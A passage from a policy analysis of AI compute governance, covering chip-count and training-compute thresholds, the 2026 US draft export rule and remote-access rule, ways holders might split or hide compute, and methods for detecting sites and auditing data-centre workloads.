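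A technical condition makes the hardware less suitable for large training runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes pods, which are fixed groups of chips with fast connections inside the group and severely limited communication outside it. The MIRI draft uses a similar idea to define a cluster, counting together machines in the same place, machines whose links exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, and machines networked to work together. It also caps the memory of an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, partly because chips with modest speed and large memories could be useful for illicit training spread over many sites.

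Suppose two sites are training a model with 100 billion parameters and exchange one 16-bit number per parameter, or 200 gigabytes in total, after every adjustment. Each exchange takes 64 seconds over a 25-gigabit-per-second link, but half a second at 3,200 gigabits per second, a speed available to servers in large training clusters. On the slow link, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. However, newer methods exchange data less often, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that leading AI companies continue to publish research on them. A bandwidth limit that prevents joint training one year may therefore fail to prevent it the next.

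Conditions on individual chips do not limit how much computing power a buyer can accumulate, so they need to be combined with a limit on quantity. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider some chip sales to China case by case if each chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). These sales still required a licence. An H100 is below that TPP limit, so a buyer with enough H100s could still assemble a very powerful cluster.

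### The US draft export rule of March 2026

The US government briefly considered a scheme that combined the two. Its draft export rule would have graded foreign buyers, including those in allied countries, by the number of advanced chips they wanted. President Biden's earlier rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had promised to replace, graded buyers mainly by country. Close allies could receive unlimited chips, much of the world faced caps, and countries of concern received none.

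The government did not publish the draft, but the Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis described a document they had seen.

| Size of installation | Conditions in the draft, as Reuters reported them |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Could still need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that prevents linking them to other chips to form a cluster |
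| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export-control officials as well |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment by the buyer's country in US AI data centres, or security guarantees |

Russia and other blacklisted countries would have remained under the existing bans.

Press accounts differ on the lowest band. Reuters emphasised that even an installation with fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, which relied on Bloomberg's reporting, described a simplified review for shipments of up to 1,000 chips, which "may qualify for limited exemptions". Fudan University's analysts expected any exemption to be a licence exception with strict conditions. The accounts are compatible if a licence was the default and buyers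 who met the conditions could avoid it, but nobody can settle this without the text.

The accounts also differ on the unit. Reuters referred only to "chips", while the other two specified Nvidia's GB300, which is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. For the highest tier, Reuters reported that buyers would need investment or security guarantees, while Tom's Hardware reported that they would need both. Tom's Hardware also reported that inspections were possible at any level above 1,000 chips.

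The lowest band was generous if the unit was the GB300. A thousand GB300s running at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, enough to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four months. As Reuters described it, the anti-clustering software would have stopped a buyer from linking these chips to others, but not from using all 1,000 together. The exemption also relied on monitoring by exporters such as Nvidia and AMD, which would have had to report on their own customers.

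The higher bands are harder to explain by training risk alone. A developer could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days with 100,000 GB300s and in about six with 200,000, so both would need close monitoring. The step at 200,000 makes more sense as a point for negotiation between governments. The Commerce Department said it wanted to follow the model of its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had agreed to invest in the United States. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the rule could help stop chips being diverted to China, but he called its licence requirements "overly broad" and feared that the administration would use them as leverage over allies.

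The rule never took effect. Other agencies had been reviewing it since late February when the Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March, eight days after the first press reports. Freifeld, also of Reuters, quoted a US official as saying the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official told her that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the government's online notice gave no details. On 16 March the department announced the next phase of a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, which Fudan University treats as a separate initiative rather than a new version of the rule.

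### What should end an exemption

An exemption should end when the reason for it no longer applies to the holder, even if no one has done anything wrong. Inspectors will be more willing to end an exemption if the holder then faces only the ordinary duties.

Growth is the simplest case, provided the scheme measures capacity rather than the number of chips. A laboratory that replaces 16 H100s with 16 GB300s goes from 16 H100-equivalents to about 40 without adding a chip. The best time to end the exemption is when the holder orders the hardware, since installation may take only days. The MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice of planned chip transfers. It would also count broken and surplus chips as working until officials had certified their destruction, so a holder could not get below the threshold by writing off chips on paper.

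Two holders can also cross a threshold together. Under the MIRI draft, holdings below the 16-chip threshold lose their exemption if their owners combine or network the chips into a larger cluster, or move them between sites to defeat monitoring. If two laboratories with ten H100s each link them for a joint project, the cluster has 20 chips and both laboratories should lose their exemptions. They should have to report the link before they make it, because afterwards each could blame the other for an undeclared run, much as a nuclear operator who mixed exempt material with safeguarded stock could blame a shortage on the exempt material.

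A change of use matters most when the use was the reason for the exemption. A hospital that is exempt because it trains models on medical scans should lose the exemption as soon as it rents its chips to a developer of general-purpose models. If a holder is exempt because it has very few chips, a switch from inference to small training runs need not matter. Under the MIRI draft, prohibited training would end an exemption regardless of the amount of hardware. Analysts at Fudan University inferred that, under the US draft, a buyer who moved chips from their approved location or used them for an unapproved purpose could have lost its exemption. They added that existing US export law could then have barred other companies from servicing the chips.

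Failure to report needs more judgment. Most missed declarations will be late forms, so a reminder and a month's grace would be reasonable before the exemption lapses. A false figure or a refusal to answer should end the exemption at once. The scheme should not renew exemptions automatically when a holder says nothing, which would repeat the flaw in the IAEA's original small quantities protocol. An exempt holder of chips could send a one-page statement each year with its total capacity, locations and main use, and keep its purchase and operating records in case inspectors need to reconstruct the exempt period.

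The rules should also specify how a holder regains an exemption. If selling a few chips restored it immediately, a company could sell them before each declaration and buy them back afterwards. Chemical inspectors avoid this problem at Schedule 2 plants by looking at the previous three years. A year below the threshold might be enough for AI hardware, which owners replace more often than chemical plants.

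### Why a fixed number goes stale

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover the first model but not its equally capable successors.

The number of chips needed for a given model falls at the same rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold would have to fall below two chips within two years to give the same protection.

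Threefold is near the middle of the older estimates, but the full range is very wide. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about four. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about three. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the last figure comes from the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and does not directly measure the compute needed to train them.

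The lowest estimate, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is a factor of about 1.6 a year if the training data and model size stay the same. That restriction matters for a regulator because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains might come from better data, which can keep a developer below a threshold just as easily as a better algorithm can. Epoch AI thinks the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, also finds faster progress than earlier work, though its results are broadly consistent with that work.

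MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate in the range. It finds that the least compute needed to match an existing level of capability halves every two months. The estimate depends partly on the author's subjective weights for different levels of capability. A commenter on the forum version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, thinks the method overestimates the rate but that 3× per year is too low.

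| Yearly improvement | Training compute needed after two years, if 10²⁶ FLOP today | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

A legislature could keep up with the lowest rate by revising its threshold every few years, but at the highest rate any threshold would be badly out of date before a normal law could pass. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the threefold rate. Given this uncertainty, a regulator could reasonably plan for threefold annual progress and have a procedure ready in case it is tenfold.

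Revising the threshold does not help with capabilities that developers add with little compute after the main training run. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The MIRI draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, but that is 1 per cent of the compute for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, so most fine-tuning of the resulting model would fall below the limit. None of the threshold rules that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares places any duty on inference either.

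### Raising, lowering or indexing the threshold

One reason to raise thresholds is that a fixed threshold covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. Its median forecast is 165 by the end of 2028, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 306. The forecast's growth rates imply a projected total of about 77 by the end of 2026. As the total grows, the EU's AI Office will have to supervise more models that are no longer close to the frontier.

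*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a threshold of 10²⁶ because only a few companies can train at that scale, and only once or twice a year. The forecast suggests this will be temporary. It projects 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, about as many as it implies above 10²⁵ two years earlier. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore delay the growth in the number of models regulators must cover by about two years.

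Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, argues instead that governments would have to lower the limit and inspect smaller holdings as training becomes more efficient. A dangerous model may first fit below the legal limit and later become trainable on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. He thinks compute controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues would try to delay this by restricting research into better training methods, though they concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. The restrictions would affect far more people than data centre inspections would, but a government that rejected them would have to accept that its chip threshold would work only for a limited time.

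The two sides disagree partly because they want the threshold for different purposes. A regulator should raise it as the frontier moves if the aim is to supervise the most advanced models of the day, but lower it if the aim is to control a particular dangerous capability that takes less and less compute to achieve. A scheme could use both kinds of threshold, requiring full audits above a rising one and a short declaration above a falling one. Inspectors would then use the declarations to decide which smaller models to test.

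Indexing would adjust the threshold automatically. A law could divide its threshold by three every January, but the accuracy of that adjustment would depend on the efficiency estimate behind it. The law could instead set the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as a tenth. This would keep the focus on the frontier, but one company's very large run could exempt most of its rivals, and developers do not always disclose how much compute they used.

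Another proposal would raise the thresholds by a small amount every day, on a published schedule. It is meant for a regime that forbids the largest training runs, and the gradual increases would avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends. If someone discovered a more efficient training method, an international board of experts could quickly vote to lower the thresholds. A model's compute total would include the compute used to train any earlier models that supplied its training data, so developers could not use distillation to avoid the thresholds.

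A threshold that rises by 0.1 per cent a day grows by about 44 per cent in a year. If efficiency also improves threefold in that year, the permitted runs become equivalent to runs 4.3 times as large using the old methods. The threshold would have to fall by about 0.3 per cent a day just to offset the efficiency gain. The schedule would therefore allow much faster growth in capabilities than its daily steps suggest, unless the board kept lowering the thresholds to account for ordinary progress as well as major discoveries.

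Someone also needs the power to change the thresholds in time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. California's annual review can only recommend changes to the legislature. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the training and chip thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto, so either country could undo an urgent reduction by withholding its consent. It would be safer to keep the lower threshold in force until the council agreed to raise it.

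Lowering a threshold also brings in companies that bought their chips when they were exempt. If the training limit in the earlier example fell from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, the chip threshold for a 90-day detection time would fall from 3,200 H100s to 320. Inspectors would need time to visit the new holders, who would need time to prepare. Scher and colleagues discuss a staged start for their proposed treaty, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under control within ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. They warn that the delay would give states more opportunity to hide chips. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring every newly covered holder to declare its chips at once and phasing in only the inspections.

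## Preventing holders from splitting or hiding compute

Every exemption for small holdings gives holders a reason to divide large ones. If a scheme exempts anyone with fewer than 1,600 H100s, a company that owns 6,400 could spread them over five subsidiaries with 1,280 each, and every subsidiary would be exempt. Together, the chips could still perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 45 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. The chemical weapons exemption for small laboratories has this weakness. The nuclear exemption avoids it by counting a state's total stock.

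A lower threshold makes splitting more expensive. At 400 chips, the company would need at least 17 subsidiaries, and more people would know about the arrangement. But a lower threshold also burdens harmless holders, so it is usually better to apply the threshold to the combined total of a divided holding.

### Adding up by owner, link or customer

The simplest method is to add up the compute held by a company, its parents and its subsidiaries. The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's chip export rule of January 2025, did this in a provision that let certain approved companies build data centres abroad if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied or partner countries. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the percentage covered the chips of "the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities", so a company could not change it by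 moving chips to an affiliate.

The same rule exempted small orders from licensing, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. Ten affiliated recipients could have received about 17,000 a year between them, unless the government treated them as a single recipient.

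Counting chips by owner also misses independent companies that work together. A scheme can therefore add together the chips at separate sites if a network lets those sites work as one. Almost every data centre is on the internet, so the rule has to define which links count. The MIRI draft treaty sets a threshold of 25 gigabits a second, which an inspector can measure. The alternative is to count sites together if they share work. A holder cannot avoid that test by slowing a cable, but inspectors need evidence of what the software does.

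Totaling compute by customer attributes it to the end user, who may never own or see a chip. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the compute policy researcher Lennart Heim points out that AI chips differ from missiles because a user can access them remotely.

The table applies each method to four invented arrangements and shows the largest number of chips that it would attribute to any one holder.

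| Arrangement | By owner | By link | By customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five subsidiaries with 1,280 chips each, not linked, all working for the parent | 6,400 | 1,280 | 6,400 |
| Two independent laboratories with 1,000 chips each, linked for a joint project | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A developer renting all 1,000 chips from each of four unrelated cloud companies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| A cloud company with 5,000 chips at one site, shared equally by 500 customers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 |

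No method catches every arrangement at a threshold of 1,600. Counting by customer works best for the first three, but it depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are and reporting them truthfully. In the last case, the cloud company should still have to declare its chips, because its records show whether a customer is growing.

### The US rule on remote access

The United States now combines all three methods in a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

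The rule addresses a gap in earlier controls. Since 2023, companies headquartered in China had been unable to lawfully buy the most advanced chips, even through third countries, but they could apparently rent time on chips located there. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

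Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' total processing performance. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

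National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s would exceed the limit. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s would take just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the limit is low compared with what frontier developers use. It is also less than half the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for small orders. However, that allowance covered shipments to a recipient, while the new limit covers the computing power that restricted companies can use.

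The count covers one data centre or several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and that digital links are enough. Suppose a Norwegian operator runs two such sites as a single pool, and rents 500 H100s at one to a Chinese company and 300 at the other to the German subsidiary of a second Chinese company. The total of 800 is over the limit, although neither site nor customer exceeds it alone.

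According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers access for a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. So a Chinese company cannot avoid the count by hiring a Singaporean firm to do the training.

This method of counting has two large gaps. First, as the law firms describe the limit, it applies to a data centre or a linked group, so it does not add up what one customer rents from unrelated providers. The providers' sites might count as linked if that customer's software joined the rented chips into one training run, but the definition does not clearly settle this. Second, National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips.

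The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The exemption doesn't cover anything that generates new content, and the supplier must report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. Like other exemptions based on use, this one depends on what software the chips run.

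The text is also unclear about how long the exception lasts. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the preamble gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, whereas the rule itself exempts them. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### Customer checks and changes of use

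A chip supplier seldom knows who rents the chips after delivery. The rule therefore expects suppliers to obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, including checks on whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

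Without this presumption, a supplier could protect itself by not asking questions, and a data centre could protect its customers by keeping poor records. But the presumption puts honest data centres in a difficult position if local privacy law or a confidentiality clause prevents them from naming customers.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre with 700 H100s rented to Chinese companies signs a contract for another 100, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its approval, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that overseas data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Katten recommends that operators track the computing power allocated to each group of related customers across linked sites, and that contracts give operators the right to audit customers and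 suspend service. It also recommends that lenders check compliance before financing a data centre, which would add another set of records.

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. If the 90 days run from publication, the deadline is 17 February 2027.

The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. This removes the country tiers, the exemption for small orders, the special approvals for data centres and the controls on exporting model weights. The new rule bases its controls mainly on who uses the chips, but it also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from the licence requirement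 for these countries if the supplier reports each month.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS's powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. Renting out a chip moves neither the chip nor any software to the customer. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS guidance saying that, for this reason, the export regulations did not cover providing computational capacity.

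BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. A company challenging the rule could argue that BIS would not have asked Congress for a power it already had.

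Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls. This argument is strongest for new shipments, since sending a chip abroad is plainly an export and BIS has long made exports conditional on how the buyer will use the goods. It is weaker for chips that have been in the same foreign building for two years, because BIS has to argue that a new customer's login turns the operator's continued possession into a transfer.

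The 90-day requirement is the most doubtful part. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift, or define "significant" for this purpose. The stated penalty is that operators without a licence may "face future export restrictions". This could still work, because a data centre that cannot buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors, but it is not a clear ban on the existing service.

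BIS also claims some past rentals were already illegal. An October 2023 control requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. BIS now says the control always covered cases where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the data centre's computing power, and it urges violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

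The older control could catch sites that the new limit misses. If a Chinese company rents 600 chips in a data centre with 1,000 H100s, its share is 60 per cent, but those chips total only about 9.5 million TPP. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a restricted customer would exceed the new limit with less than 1 per cent of the chips. Using both a share and an absolute amount also makes sense for an inspection scheme, provided that holders know both limits in advance.

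### Training spread over several sites

Splitting a compute holding would matter less if the separate parts could not train a model together. Slow links between sites make joint training harder, but newer methods reduce this problem by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes.

Suppose each exchange takes 64 seconds, as on the 25-gigabit link in the earlier example, and each training step takes 10 seconds. If training pauses during each exchange, the chips are idle about 86 per cent of the time when the sites exchange updates after every step, but just over 1 per cent of the time when the sites exchange them every 500 steps.

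Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such a method in *DiLoCo* (2023). With eight groups of chips, they matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, though their models had at most 400 million parameters. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method on machines across three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The chips spent about 83 per cent of the time computing when spread around the world, and 96 per cent when all were in the United States.

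*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger training run over the internet, of a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. This is about half of the 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI draft, a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and less than a two-hundredth of California's threshold.

These results are much more worrying for a scheme with a low limit than for one that covers only the largest models. Ten thousand H100s at one site would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. Split across ten exempt sites of 1,000 each, they would need about 35 days if the distance between sites wasted 17 per cent of their computing time, as it did for INTELLECT-1. Six extra days is a short delay for a holder who wants to avoid inspection. But the estimate assumes that the loss would stay the same with far more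 chips and that the resulting model would be just as good. The smaller experiments do not establish either assumption.

Memory also limits very small sites. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 100-billion-parameter model needs about 1,600 gigabytes before counting temporary data. The MIRI draft allows an unmonitored cluster 1,280 gigabytes, which is not enough for a full copy. Developers could use more compact number formats or divide the model between sites, but dividing it would require much more frequent communication.

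Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because each site can generate attempts at a task on its own and send back the text. Inference is easier still, because copies of a model answering different questions hardly need to communicate. A limit on each site therefore does not restrict the total number of copies.

Large developers also have reasons other than evasion to train across several sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model in multiple data centres. A per-site threshold would undercount the compute used in such a run. A scheme should therefore apply its training threshold to the whole run and require developers to declare every site used.

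### Finding undeclared sites

Inspectors can add up only the chips they know about. Chip sales records are the best place to start, because few companies make advanced chips and each sale leaves an invoice. An inspectorate could subtract the chips that owners had certifiably destroyed from the number sold, then compare the result with the number at declared sites.

Holders could hide compute even if the ledger were good. If manufacturers had sold 2 million H100s and inspectors could account for 98.5 per cent of them, 30,000 would be missing, and the ledger would not show where they were. Clerical errors and broken chips in warehouses would explain some of these, but 30,000 is enough to fill 18 sites with 1,600 each.

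The American reporting duty for the five higher-risk countries is a good model for a useful entry. Suppliers that rely on the exemption for US-owned recipients must report the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review (2026). Records from the big chip designers would still omit chips that a restricted company designed itself and had made at a foreign factory. The November rule also tightens the controls on that route.

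Electricity use provides an independent check on declared chip counts. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. At roughly 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, a site that declares 2,000 should draw about 2 megawatts. If it draws 8, inspectors have reason to ask what other equipment is running there.

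Power use is much less helpful for identifying undeclared sites. A thousand H100s draw about a megawatt, roughly as much as 800 American homes, and many factories use that much. Suppose a region has 10,000 buildings with similar power use, five of which hide AI chips. A screening method that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary buildings would produce about 100 false leads and at most five real ones. Inspectors would need customs or ownership records to shorten the list.

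Satellite images can show cooling equipment, new substations and construction work. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, which is also the size above which BIS told exporters in May 2025 to look more closely at data centres. The new limit of 758 H100s corresponds to less than 1 megawatt, far too little for satellites to detect reliably. A holder that splits 10,000 chips between ten ordinary-looking buildings would also keep each building well below the detection limit.

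Whistleblowers can reveal a site of any size. Their chance of doing so depends on how many people know the secret and how willing each is to speak:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − yearly chance per person)^(people × years)

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used secrets that had eventually come out to estimate the yearly chance that any one insider would expose a secret. His lowest estimate, based on the US surveillance programme PRISM, was about four in a million. At that rate, a project with 1,000 insiders would have about a 1 per cent chance of exposure in three years. At a rate of one in a thousand, the chance would be about 95 per cent.

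Neither figure applies easily to a hidden data centre. Grimes's estimate for PRISM counted far more people than probably knew about the programme, so it understates how likely each insider was to leak. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but staff in an authoritarian state may all face the same threat of prison. An inspectorate can make reports more likely by offering rewards, safe reporting channels and help with leaving the country.

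Several weak detection methods can work well together. Suppose that, within a year, sales records have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a hidden site, insiders 30 per cent, power data 20 per cent and satellite images 10 per cent. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 per cent. But a government that hides its own site can falsify customs records, supply the electricity and silence the staff, so all the methods may fail at once. These numbers are more plausible when a private company hides a site that its government wants to find.

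Inspectors still have to follow up a lead from any of these sources by visiting the site. A national regulator can get a search warrant for a domestic site, but an inspectorate would need something like the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections to visit one abroad. The United States currently relies on trade pressure instead. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies.

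## Inspecting data centres: how often, how closely and with what rights

Once a holder has declared a data centre, inspections can range from counting its chips to monitoring them all year. The table lists the main methods from lightest to heaviest. No AI inspectorate uses such a scale, and most of the methods beyond counting exist only as proposals or prototypes. None of the methods is designed to find undeclared sites.

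| Method | What it shows | What it exposes | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware inventory | Installed capacity | The site's size and equipment | Yes, if inspectors can enter |
| Workload records | What the holder says the chips did | Research priorities and customers | Partly: companies can keep records, but auditors have no proven way to check them |
| Sampled checks of chips | Whether a random sample matches the records | Code, data or weights, unless something shields them | In prototypes, and not yet against a hostile state |
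| Continuous monitoring | What happens between visits | Patterns of work, and perhaps data passing between chips | Cameras and power meters do, but specialised devices need development |
| Short-notice visits | Whether the site matches its declarations on a day the holder did not choose | Whatever inspectors may see or ask about | Yes, where inspectors have a right of entry |

### Counting the hardware

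In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She considered how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it needed international cooperation, who would want to use it and how soon it could start.

One of these tools is the itemised list of nuclear material at each plant. Krawec's AI equivalent is a confidential hardware inventory, in which a data centre would list its chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, and networking and cooling equipment. She gives it low feasibility, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. The two judgments are compatible, because counting is easy once the operator lets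 inspectors in, but no international body can demand the list. A national government could require one by law.

Krawec rates two other tools higher. The IAEA keeps a database of news reports, company announcements, journal articles and other public sources, which its software updates twice a day and its analysts review by hand. She considers a similar database for AI highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from governments or developers. She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and could add summaries of their compute use, but this would depend on their goodwill. She recommends comparing public sources, voluntary reports and inspectors' findings, as the IAEA does.

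A count is valid only for the day of the visit, so inspectors would also install cameras to check that declared chips stay in the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an alternative in which chips confirm their location by answering signals from servers around the world. If a reply takes a thousandth of a second, the chip cannot be more than 150 km from the server, because the signal travels there and back no faster than light. This method needs no visit, but it gives only a rough location. Each chip also identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can have a different machine answer in the chip's place.

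### Recording what the chips did

An auditor needs workload records to learn what the chips have been doing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify now or soon.

Auditors can use such records to show that a site has too little unverified computing time for a forbidden run. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If auditors confirm how 6.8 million were used, the other 400,000 would allow about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP of training at 40 per cent of peak speed. That is too little for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but two months with the same gap would allow one.

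The most detailed plan for such records comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants developers to slow down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose "verified compute allocation disclosures". A company would log every job its chips run, with the chip type, chip-hours, time and user. Entries for research would include the code and data, and would link to any further jobs or AI agents the job started. Entries for inference would give the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. They would also include a transcript, unless the company has promised to keep no data.

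The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen admit that this boundary is hard to define. The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. They give two invented examples, one for a company with no limit on capabilities work and one for a company that has cut it back:

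| Use of compute | No limit | Cut back |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work, including customer traffic later used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving other customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that screens for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

A third-party auditor would check the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor must confirm both that the company used its visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute elsewhere. Lifland argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI development needs both checks. For example, a company that had promised to wait before using a new model internally could break that promise by running the model on chips the auditor did not know about. A January 2026 proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels for confidence in audits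 of the model itself, as opposed to audits of chip use.

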